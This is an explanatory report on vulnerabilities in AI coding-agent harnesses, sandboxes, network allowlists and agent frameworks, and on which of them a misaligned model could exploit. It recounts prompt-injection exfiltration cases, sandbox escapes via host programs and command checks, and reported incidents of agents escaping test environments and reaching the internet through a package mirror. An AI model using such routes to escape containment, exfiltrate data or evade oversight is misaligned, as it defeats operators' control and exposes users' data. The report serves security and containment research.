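# What the public record of agent harness vulnerabilities implies for containing misaligned models

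## Agent harnesses, sandboxes and containment

An AI agent is a language model running inside software, called an agent harness, that lets it act on a computer. The model only produces text. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the actions specified in that text and applies rules about which actions to permit. The best-known harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are made for programmers and can read, edit and run a codebase. An agent with that much access can do harm by mistake, by following instructions that an attacker has planted, or because the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Containment is the attempt to set limits on the agent that hold in all these cases.

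Security researchers have published many flaws in those limits, and in 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

### From model to agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles a developer's request, such as fixing a failing test. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's message. The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

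The model only proposes actions, and the harness performs them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a more restrictive harness design, concludes that the harness is the natural place to govern what an agent does. A prompt instruction to leave a folder alone does not govern the agent in this sense. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats such guidance as context for the model and uses "enforced" only for checks outside the model's discretion.

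*Authority Is Not a String* also sorts what the model reads by how much trust it deserves. It treats the developer's request and private settings as trusted, and project files and command output as untrusted because other people may have written them. The model receives all of this as one run of text, so an outsider can plant text that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

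People use the word "harness" loosely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses, ranging from about 100 lines to around a million, and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. "Scaffold" is a near-synonym, used here with the same meaning. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is a program that wraps a whole agent to run it through a benchmark.

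### The boundaries one task meets

When the agent asks to run the failing test, a permission check applies rules that allow some actions, forbid others and refer the rest to the user. Referral works only if the user reads the prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% figure is not an error rate. Anthropic has since offered a mode in which a second model handles approvals, and that model misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should catch.

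Users can also set a harness to approve every action automatically. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses on coding tasks with malicious material planted in the environment. Automatic approval raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 29.2% to 95.6%. All the tests used one model, GLM-5.2, and another model might resist more or fewer attacks.

Once approved, a command ideally runs in a sandbox, an environment that should keep the agent's code away from the host machine and other systems. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Coverage is often incomplete. Bolin notes that Codex applies its sandbox to its own command-line tool, while tools the user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own guardrails. Five of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and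 colleagues examined had no built-in sandbox, and users had to switch on Claude Code's sandbox themselves.

Sandboxes also differ in how they separate the agent from the host. A container shares the host's operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, and relies on it for isolation, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is separated from the host by another layer of software, the hypervisor. An agent that takes complete control of the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Containers remain common because virtual machines start more slowly and use more computing resources. Some operators use both. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test of container breakouts in which every container ran inside a hardened virtual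 machine, so that a model that escaped its container would still be inside the virtual machine.

The agent needs network access to fetch the missing library. Egress control restricts which outside destinations a system can send data to, usually through an allowlist. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a setup in which all traffic passes through a proxy server outside the sandbox, which forwards requests to approved domains and refuses others. Anthropic's product documentation adds that the filter does not otherwise inspect the traffic, so data can still be stolen through an approved domain. An outside party reported such a case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic itself, whose address had to be on the allowlist for the product to function. Anthropic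 wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

To keep agents from contacting public software sites, many organisations run a package mirror, an internal server that downloads libraries from the internet and gives copies to the sandboxes. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July 2026 incident that its research containers used a mirror built on a product called Artifactory, partly to reduce direct contact with the outside. But a mirror needs its own internet connection and serves many agents at once, so a sandbox that can reach it is no better isolated than the mirror itself. OpenAI's agents used their mirror both to leave one another messages and to get online.

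Uploading the finished repair to a shared repository requires a credential, such as a password, key or token. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in 1975 that a program should hold only the privileges its job requires. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely do the opposite by default, with access to the user's files, credentials and network as soon as they are installed.

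In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defences that scan for suspicious instructions had little to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Claude Cowork avoids part of the problem by keeping the user's credentials on the host and giving its virtual machine only a limited token for each session.

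Files that an agent writes inside its sandbox can cause commands to run outside it, even after the agent has stopped. When the developer opens the repaired project in an editor, programs on the host that trust the folder read its files, including files that set what those programs will run. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) summarises research that the security firm Pillar Security published in July 2026, in which the agent wrote a file without leaving its sandbox and a trusted program later ran it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex partly blocks this route by making certain configuration folders read-only, even where the agent may otherwise write. A complete defence is harder because the purpose of a coding agent is to produce files that somebody will run.

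### Vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and disclosure

A vulnerability is a defect in software or design that lets someone do what its rules should prevent. *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported one in a coding harness that had first appeared a month earlier. Text from an attacker could lead the agent to switch off its file sandbox without the user being asked for approval. In a misconfiguration, the software is sound, but someone has set up a safeguard wrongly or never turned it on. AISI gives the example of a container that runs with excessive privileges over its host. Installing a new version of the software fixes a vulnerability but not a misconfiguration.

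Misconfiguration may be common around agents, because many safeguards are off by default. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses and found that about half of the implementations they could confirm were opt-in. This slightly overstates the problem, because one of the ten mechanisms is automatic approval, which is safer off. The finding also covers only default settings, not how users later change them. Zhu and colleagues could not establish whether the mechanism existed in 112 of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, and closed-source products had more of these gaps.

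Most published vulnerabilities go through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and withholds the details until a fix is released or a deadline passes, commonly 90 days. The maker then publishes an advisory that describes the vulnerability and lists the affected versions. The advisory usually also lists the first safe version, which was 0.1.2-alpha.2 for the DeepSeek flaw.

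The flaw may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label made up of the year and a serial number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations can issue these identifiers, many of them software makers numbering flaws in their own products, so practice varies. One piece of research may produce several CVEs. A flaw in an online service that only its maker runs often gets none, since customers have nothing to update, and a misconfiguration at a single company gets none. CVE counts therefore partly reflect reporting habits.

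Advisories commonly carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, with 9.0 and above rated critical. A flaw scores higher the more damage it allows and the easier it is to exploit, with the most points for ease going to flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account or a victim's help. This scale suits outside attackers. It gives a lower score to a flaw that can be exploited only by someone who can already run commands on the machine, but a coding agent has that ability as part of its normal work.

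Some vulnerabilities are zero-days, flaws the maker has not fixed because it did not know about them. They do not appear in the public record until somebody discloses them. OpenAI (2026) stated that its models got onto the internet in July through a zero-day in Artifactory, which the company later reported to the vendor.

### Five outcomes

Press accounts of an AI "breaking out" can refer to any of five events, which differ a good deal in how serious they are.

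| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Escape | A model's actions take effect outside the environment that its operators meant to confine it to |
| Unauthorised internet access | A model reaches internet addresses that its operators meant to block |
| Data exfiltration | Data leave a system without permission |
| Weight exfiltration | The data that leave are the model's own parameters, from which someone could run a copy elsewhere |
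| Rogue deployment | Agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them |

Whether an action counts as an escape depends on where it takes effect, not on where the agent's process runs. If a program on the host runs a file that the agent wrote, that is an escape, even if the agent's process never left the sandbox. Unauthorised internet access normally counts as an escape too, even when the sandbox has not been breached. On May 26, 2026, agents at OpenAI reached the internet through the package mirror without having to break out of a container first.

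An agent can also escape its sandbox without gaining internet access. According to OpenAI, on July 9 an agent took control of the virtual machine that held its test sandbox and then tried to reach the internet. Outbound network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent stayed offline for part of that night before getting online through the mirror.

Data exfiltration requires neither of these. In the Claude Cowork case, the files left by a permitted route while the sandbox remained intact. An agent can also use the internet without exfiltrating data, for example to look something up. Other cases combine the outcomes. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation, that could let an agent send data to destinations off the allowlist.

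An agent that escapes its sandbox usually still has no access to the model's weights. A harness such as Codex sends prompts to a model on other servers and receives text back, so escaping onto a developer's laptop brings the agent no closer to the weights. However, an agent whose assigned work takes it onto the systems that store the weights might copy them out through a channel it already has, without escaping first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists more isolated sandboxes, restrictions on internet access and tighter control over model weights as separate measures.

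A rogue deployment can run entirely on the developer's own hardware. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the independent evaluator METR, concludes that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. To start one on company hardware, agents would need computing resources and some way of going unnoticed. They could do this without stolen weights, although stolen weights would allow a rogue deployment somewhere the developer could not switch it off.

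### What a list of flaws could show

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. Researchers usually have a model play the attacker and measure how often monitoring and restrictions stop it. The result applies to real use only if the real harness confines the model as tightly as the researchers assumed. If the real harness has a vulnerability that the test omits, the result overstates how well the safeguards work.

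Published flaws are evidence that such holes exist, but estimating a probability requires a base rate, which is the number of events per unit of exposure, such as an agent run or a year of harness use. Advisories report events but rarely exposure. Most of the flaws they describe already have a fix when the advisory is published, and many were found by people who could study the software from outside, without time pressure or monitoring. A confined model would be working from the inside against whatever flaws remained, perhaps with only a few attempts before somebody noticed. It is therefore unclear whether the published flaws are evidence about that model's chances of escaping.

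## What flaws have been disclosed in agent harnesses

Some researchers have compiled hundreds of existing advisories about agent software into datasets and sorted them by type of error. Others, mostly at security firms, have looked for new flaws in named products and described a handful at a time. The datasets better show which errors are common, but most of the software in them is not an agent harness. The individual disclosures are better evidence about containment because they usually identify which boundary failed, whereas advisories rarely do.

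### Errors in the advisory datasets

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. It searched for terms such as "llm", "claude" and "langchain", then checked by hand what each of the 133 affected packages was for. Of these packages, 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, and they accounted for 226 of the advisories. Another 16, including some databases, were common in language-model systems but also had other uses. The remaining 33 had little to do with language models.

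GitHub's advisories classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software error. Shifat and colleagues counted 99 types, and injection flaws were the largest group. In an injection flaw, a program puts outside data into a command, database query or web page without proper checks, and part of the data then runs as code. Five of the ten most common labels are forms of injection. They appear 95 times in total, although one advisory can carry several labels. Unsafe deserialization, in which software rebuilds objects from stored data and may run an attacker's code in the process, appears 22 times. Path traversal, which gives access to files outside the intended folder, appears 18 times. The other three labels in the top ten cover ways to overload a system, which have little to do with containment.

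No weakness specific to language models emerged, partly because a CWE label describes the mistake in the code and not how an attacker reaches it. A command injection flaw gets the same label whether the attacker types the command or plants text that leads a model to write it.

To recover some of this missing information, Shifat and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, using a list of language-model risks from the security organisation OWASP. They assigned 44 to supply chain risk, meaning a weakness in a component that the application relies on. They labelled 20 as excessive agency, meaning that a model has more freedom or permission than is safe, and 18 as prompt injection. Seven advisories had prompt injection, excessive agency and unsafe handling of the model's output together. Those seven come closest to the problem of containing an agent, because outside text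 steers the model and the surrounding software then acts on the result without adequate checks.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asked more directly which flaws depend on a model. They gathered 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five security researchers then worked out how an attacker would exploit each flaw. They judged 2,772 of the flaws unrelated to language models, and the remaining 116 make up a dataset called LiLCVE. Only 41 of these require a model to take part in the attack. The other 75 affect language-model software, but an attacker could exploit them without the model doing anything.

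In 20 of the 41 flaws, the software executes code or expressions written by the model. Seven more involve database queries written by the model, and another seven involve the model choosing a tool or its inputs in a way that triggers a privileged action. The remaining seven arise when software displays or interprets the model's output unsafely. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 flaws were rated critical, a larger share than in any of their comparison groups. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's abstract and main text give different figures.

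The 41 flaws are 1.4% of the 2,888 records that Ma and colleagues started with. Those records cover many kinds of AI software, including libraries for handling model files, where no agent is involved. The percentage therefore does not measure how often model behaviour plays a part in harness flaws.

The same problem affects the dataset in *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 529 flaws reported between January 2023 and October 2024. The 75 affected projects range from training frameworks to chat interfaces. Front-end applications account for 210 of the flaws, and tools for logging and operations for 124. Orchestration frameworks, the category closest to agent harnesses, account for 33, and plugins and external tools for four. The most common root cause was poor control of resources such as files, and path traversal alone caused 130 flaws.

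Wang and colleagues assigned 28 flaws to a CWE category for software that trusts a model's output. CWE therefore has at least one category specific to generative AI, although Shifat and colleagues saw no new class of weakness in the advisories they studied.

All three datasets point to familiar software errors, but they are not independent, because each draws on GitHub's advisory database and two rely heavily on huntr. Huntr supplied about two-thirds of the candidate flaws that Wang and colleagues examined by hand. All three datasets also omit undisclosed flaws.

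A newer count covers software closer to the harness. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reported 253 verified flaws across 118 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Such tools can weaken an agent's otherwise strong confinement because a harness such as Codex does not apply its own sandbox to them.

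### Host programs that trust the agent's files

These flaws follow the route described earlier, in which a program on the host acts on files that the agent has written in the project folder. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws of this general kind. The security researcher Ari Marzouk had found them over six months and named them IDEsaster, after integrated development environments (IDEs), the editors in which programmers work. The flaws affected products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. An attacker could use the flaws to steal data or run commands on the developer's machine. Twenty-four of them received CVE identifiers.

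The attacks used prompt injection to make the agent take certain actions that the harness was designed to allow without asking the user. Ordinary editor features then responded to the resulting changes. For some of the flaws, the action was writing a file inside the project, which the affected products allowed by default. The permission check worked as intended, but its designers had assumed that such writes were harmless.

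Marzouk told The Hacker News that the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software" when considering possible attacks. They treated its features as safe because these had existed for years without an agent that could trigger them. Every AI editor Marzouk tested was vulnerable to several of the same attacks, which suggests a shared assumption rather than separate mistakes. Some makers issued CVEs, while Anthropic addressed the flaws affecting Claude Code with a security warning, which leaves users to avoid the danger themselves.

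IDEsaster mostly concerned agents that relied on approval rules, while Pillar Security's research covered agents with sandboxes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published on July 20, described seven flaws in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Each could let an agent get past a sandbox or an approval rule, typically so that code ran on the developer's machine.

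| Product | What failed | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a project file that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox's file rules missed some version-control settings, which the editor then acted on | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The host ran commands from a configuration file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0; CVE-2026-48124 |
| Antigravity | The host ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |
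| Codex | An approval rule trusted a command because of its name | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach a privileged service outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's rules left some operating system features open | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |

The first four cases belong with IDEsaster because the harm came from a host program acting on project files. The Codex case concerns a command check. In one of the last two cases, the agent could get a program with greater privileges to do what the agent itself was not allowed to do. In the other, the sandbox's own rules were too loose. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to a design that allowed everything except a list of known dangers, so it did not block dangers missing from the list.

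Google gave its two Antigravity flaws a lower rating because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or rely on the developer trusting a malicious project. The rating reflects how easily an outsider could exploit the flaws, and Google did not dispute that they were valid. Pillar sells software that monitors what host programs do with agents' files, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the vendors' fixes support its account of the other five flaws.

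According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, the security firm Cymulate described a similar problem earlier in 2026, before Pillar did. In that case, configuration files created inside a sandbox later ran outside it.

### Whether these were escapes

Pillar used the word "escapes" in the title of its series, but Techzine reports that Pillar's researchers do not consider these classic sandbox escapes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* also calls them escapes in its title, but includes a passage headed "The escape that isn't one".

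The doubt arises because people usually picture an escape as a process breaking out of its isolation. No process broke out when Cursor or Antigravity ran a project file that the agent was allowed to write, and someone inspecting the sandbox afterwards could find it intact, with every rule obeyed.

Cohen and colleagues divide the boundary around an agent into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox do with what it has written. A sandbox controls only the first two. Developers who assume that an agent confined to the project folder cannot affect the host are relying on what the researchers call an "imaginary or perceived boundary", because nothing restricts how outside programs use what the agent writes.

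For the machine's owner, the result is much the same as a conventional breakout. These cases count as escapes because the definition given earlier depends on where an agent's actions take effect. If it depended only on where the agent's process runs, an operator could count this agent as contained while its code was running on the host.

Taken literally, though, that definition covers too much. If a developer reads, approves and installs the agent's code, the agent's work has taken effect outside the sandbox, but nobody would call that an escape, because someone with authority over the machine decided to run the code. In Pillar's cases, the developer made no such decision; the editor or another program acted on the agent's files as part of its routine work. Some cases will still be borderline, such as when a developer approves a long change after a quick glance.

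The sandbox did not fully hold in some of the seven cases. Antigravity's loose sandbox rules let an agent run code outside it in a fairly conventional way, and Cursor's file rules did not cover some settings they should have protected. Cohen and colleagues also allow for exceptions, writing that in "almost every case" the agent did not need to break the sandbox directly.

"Escape" therefore fairly describes the consequence, as long as it does not imply that the isolation broke. The difference affects what a vendor must fix. Tighter sandbox rules would fix the Antigravity flaw, but stronger isolation around the agent would not help where a trusted program collects the agent's files and runs them.

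### Command and permission checks

Permission checks often compare the text of a command with a list of approved commands. The operating system's command interpreter then reads the same text by more complicated rules. If the two readings differ, the harness may approve something other than what runs.

The Codex flaw that Pillar reported is a simpler version of the problem. The harness treated a command as read-only because of its name, although certain options let it do more than read. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a bounty for it as a high-severity bug. Cohen and colleagues argue that a check needs to account for the whole command, the folder it runs in and its possible side effects, which is much harder than matching names.

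Flaws in these checks are widespread among coding agents. *BadVibes* (2026), slides from the security conference Black Hat Asia, lists four command injection findings each for Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, three for Cursor, two for Gemini CLI and one for Codex. Only two of these 14 findings, both in Claude Code, have CVEs, so a count of CVEs would miss every finding in the other four products.

Sometimes a harness fails to ask for permission at all. The Hacker News reported in December 2025 that when Codex started, it ran certain commands listed in a project's configuration without asking the user (CVE-2025-61260). Someone able to alter the project could therefore run commands on the developer's machine. The DeepSeek flaw described earlier was a more serious failure of the same kind because the action it allowed without approval was switching off the agent's own file sandbox, a second safeguard.

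A faulty check is less dangerous if the command still runs inside a sandbox, which may limit what the command can do. Barbaste and colleagues found five harnesses with no built-in sandbox. In these, a command that gets past the check can do whatever the user's account allows, unless the user has added other protection.

### Network allowlists

The security startup AIR disclosed the Vercel Sandbox flaw on October 12, 2026. Its researchers showed that an agent could get data to a server off the allowlist by sending it through an approved server, so the sandbox never connected to the unapproved server directly.

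Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Smalley that "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine". He said Vercel needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, particularly since it seemed to have existed for a long time. Vercel had not commented when Smalley's article appeared, so this account of its response comes only from AIR.

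In the Claude Cowork case, the data ended up at an approved address, so the filter had correctly enforced a list that was too permissive. In the Vercel case, the data went on to a destination the operator had not approved. An allowlist controls only the first connection, so its protection depends on what the approved servers do with the data.

Data can also leave through programs that a network filter on the agent's commands may not cover. In some of the IDEsaster attacks, the editor itself sent the stolen data. The Hacker News described another flaw in which text on a web page could lead Google's Antigravity to collect credentials and code from the developer's editor and send them out through its browser tool.

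### Frameworks that store and load agent state

Developers who build their own agents often start from an agent framework, a library that supplies the basic loop, connections to tools and a way to save the agent's progress. The saved state can include the conversation and the results of tool calls. Some of that material comes from users, documents or the model itself, so the framework should treat it as untrusted when reloading the state, but several popular frameworks did not.

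*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes three flaws in how LangGraph, a framework with more than 50 million downloads a month, stores its agents' state. An attacker could combine two of them to run code on the server hosting the agent. Organisations were exposed to this combined attack if they ran LangGraph on their own servers, used particular storage options and let users control certain inputs. The hosted service offered by LangGraph's maker was not affected. Check Point, the security firm where Porat works, published the findings in June 2026 and said that updated versions fix all three flaws.

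On August 5, Porat and a colleague, Shahar Tal, presented a wider set of findings at the Black Hat USA conference. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. The Microsoft flaw was especially serious because one user could plant material in an agent's saved state that could run code when another user returned to an earlier point in a session. Microsoft fixed it before the framework's general release and paid $10,000.

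Google's flaw was in its kit's development assistant, not in the handling of saved state. Anyone who could reach the assistant over the network could use it to run code without logging in. According to Callahan, Google at first declined to call this a bug, but later issued a partial fix and paid $3,133.70. Neither this flaw nor Microsoft's received a CVE.

Tal gave larger totals, 21 findings and 12 CVEs, in an interview for Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. These may include related work, such as the team's separate presentation on Cloudflare's system for running agent-written code. In that research, the team found two critical flaws that let one customer read the secrets of others on the same machine. Cloudflare fixed them in June 2026 but published no CVEs or advisory, which Tal said was the project's policy. Tal objected because other organisations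 run their own copies of the software and might never learn that they needed to update.

Most of the flaws were familiar. Tal said programmers have known how to deal with such flaws for 20 years, and that "most of the issues were simple to fix" because the code lacked a check or contained a wrong calculation. Microsoft was an exception and replaced its whole method of saving and loading state. One CrewAI flaw came from an old component for reading PDF files. The framework's developers wanted only the text of a document, and Tal suspected they had not realised how much else the component processed.

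These flaws differ from Pillar's because the framework itself was the weak point. The August presentation was titled "No Tools Required" (Vaughan, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*) because the attacks worked even on agents without tools. If the text such an agent produces can cause code to run on the server, its actions take effect well beyond what the operator intended, whether or not anyone had set up a sandbox. The operator might reasonably have believed that the agent could only produce text.

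Other frameworks have run the model's output more directly. The news site Forkast lists two flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel from May 2026 that let crafted prompts run commands on the host. It also lists a flaw in PraisonAI, which ran model-written Python code without enforcing a sandbox. The PraisonAI flaw matches the most common category in the LiLCVE dataset.

Fixing the frameworks would not make the agents built on them safe. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application with CrewAI and with AutoGen and ran the same attacks against both. It concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe connections to tools, largely regardless of the framework. This is compatible with Check Point's results, because Check Point searched the frameworks' code for defects, while Unit 42 tested how developers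 put an application together. A developer can introduce the weaknesses Unit 42 described even if the framework's maker has made no error, and then there may be nothing to list in an advisory.

### Old errors and new assumptions

Host programs that trust project files are the most consistent weak point in these disclosures. Marzouk, Cymulate and Pillar all reported the problem, which affected competing products from several companies. Faulty command checks are also common across coding agents. There is less evidence on network filters, with one recent flaw in a filter and several leaks that bypassed the agent's own connection. Researchers may have spent more time on editors than on network filters, so the number of disclosures does not reliably show which boundary is weakest.

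The framework flaws are well described as old errors in a new place. Programmers knew about injection and unsafe deserialization long before language models existed, and the usual remedies still apply. But Tal pointed out that an attacker who once needed to find an exposed interface may now only need to talk to a chatbot. The agent often also holds credentials and has access to other systems, so a routine flaw can do more damage than in an isolated program.

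Flaws in file trust can arise even when neither the editor nor the sandbox contains a coding error. An editor that runs a project's build settings is working as designed, and this was tolerable as long as developers wrote the settings or knew where they came from. An agent can now write them after reading text from a stranger. Tools that search each program for known types of error could find missing checks in a framework, but they would be much less likely to find a problem that exists only when an agent and an editor share a folder.

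## Which disclosed flaws a misaligned model could use

Nearly all of these disclosures assume an attacker outside the system, who either plants text for an agent to read or already has a program running on the machine. A misaligned model could use some of the flaws without an outsider, but others depend on something only the outsider has. Vendors' decisions about what counts as a security issue are a poor guide to which flaws such a model could use, because vendors make them with outsiders in mind.

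### From an outside attacker to the model

*Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), a set of Black Hat Asia slides, divides an attack on a coding agent into stages: the attacker gets text in front of the model, gets past its guardrails and then has the agent do something harmful. For sandboxes, the slides assume that the attacker already runs code of their choice inside. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1*, make the same assumption for most of the flaws that their firm, Cymulate, found in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A misaligned model also starts from that position, since it chooses the commands that the harness runs.

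Several premises are needed to get from "an outsider could do this through the agent" to "the agent could do this". One is that the outsider contributed only the steering. This holds in most cases where an editor ran the agent's files, because the agent followed planted instructions using its ordinary tools. It does not hold if the outsider also supplied a server, an account or a program on the host.

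The harness must also respond to an action in the same way whatever the reason behind it. Anthropic relies on this premise in its account of containment. It lists user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers as separate risks, then recommends limits on the environment because they work against all three. For example, a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause. By the same reasoning, a flaw in the environment exposes it to all three risks. The premise is solid for sandboxes, network filters and fixed rules, but weaker for a second model that reviews commands, because that model may also consider the conversation that led to them.

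To use a flaw, the model also has to know of it or discover it, and exploit it without help. Published attacks are poor evidence that a model can do this, because people found the flaws and then told the agent what to do. An advisory can show that a certain version of a product had a way out, but not that a model would have found it.

Finally, any other conditions must hold where the model runs, and the effect must be something the operators meant to prevent.

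Outside attackers often fail because they can't get the model to cooperate, an obstacle a misaligned model doesn't face. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If an attack fails 999 times in 1,000 because the model refuses, that refusal provides nearly all the protection, and a misaligned model would not provide it. However, it is uncertain whether a misaligned model would try to get out and whether it would find the flaw. An outsider's success rate therefore can't be used to estimate the model's, or even to set an upper or lower limit on it.

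### Sorting the preconditions

| Group | Typical preconditions | What to do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Met by default | The agent obeys planted text; the attacker runs code inside the sandbox; the attacker can write to the project folder | Ignore them |
| Dependent on the deployment | A user approves or restarts something; the host has a particular program; an optional setting is on | Check whether they hold where the agent runs |
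| Normally missing | The attacker already runs code on the host; the attacker has an account elsewhere | Set the flaw aside unless something else supplies them |

Some disclosed attacks require little more than the access a coding agent already has. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox that let malicious code inside it plant settings that took effect with the host's privileges when Claude Code restarted. Kalendarov and colleagues, who reported the flaw, give the privilege required as code execution inside the sandbox, which a coding agent has by design. The user must also restart the program, which most users will do. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) covers a simpler case, in which a faulty command check let Claude Code get around limits on where it could write. The agent only had to issue the command, as long as the user had turned on "accept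 edits", which lets Claude Code change project files without asking.

Google downgraded the two Antigravity flaws because an attacker must first win a developer's trust. That requirement also belongs in the first group. It is difficult for an outsider to meet, but a misaligned agent already works in a project that the developer trusts.

Flaws that require user approval are harder to classify. Users approve most of the requests they see, and the harness often runs actions without requesting approval. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, so a flaw that nominally requires user approval may need only the classifier's approval. The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from ordinary agents that went too far, and the rate could be higher or lower for a model trying to look harmless.

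*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that uploaded files to an approved domain using the attacker's own Anthropic key, so that the files arrived in an account the attacker could open later. The attack required such an account, which a model acting alone normally lacks. Anthropic's fix rejects any request to its API without the session's own token, which would block another person's key whether it came from an outside attacker or from someone helping the model.

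A model that lacks a precondition for using a flaw can sometimes obtain it. Kalendarov and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's sandbox gave code inside it access to the user's Google login token, which also worked from other machines. An agent in that sandbox could have used the user's account in place of one of its own.

### Armadin's finding in Claude Cowork

In March 2026 the security company Armadin reported a series of flaws in the Windows version of Claude Cowork. Four days later, Anthropic replied that the report did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that, starting with that access, Armadin got a Windows service on the host to accept its commands as if they came from Anthropic's software. Armadin could then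 take full control inside Cowork's virtual machine, escape an inner sandbox into the rest of that machine, and switch off the network filter.

The attack runs from the host into the virtual machine, but a confined agent would need to go the other way. Anyone who can run programs on the host already has most of what an agent would gain by escaping. Anthropic's verdict therefore also applies when the concern is a misaligned model, and the finding is not evidence that a model can escape Cowork's virtual machine.

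Armadin's work still matters for security more broadly because it aimed to run code unnoticed where security software on company computers has difficulty inspecting it. Anthropic has acknowledged that such software cannot see into Cowork's virtual machine. This could help an intruder hide, or a model that had already reached the host by another route. The service also relied on the program connecting to it to keep sessions separate. That weakness would matter for containment if an agent could influence the program's requests, which Armadin did not show.

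How much of the agent runs on the host matters here. Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, then moved the loop to the host so that a failed virtual machine would not disable the product. The model's commands still run inside the virtual machine, so this change does not give the model the starting point that Armadin needed. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which connect the agent to outside tools, onto the host. If a user installs a connector that can run host commands, the model gains that starting point, and Anthropic leaves the choice of connectors to users and administrators.

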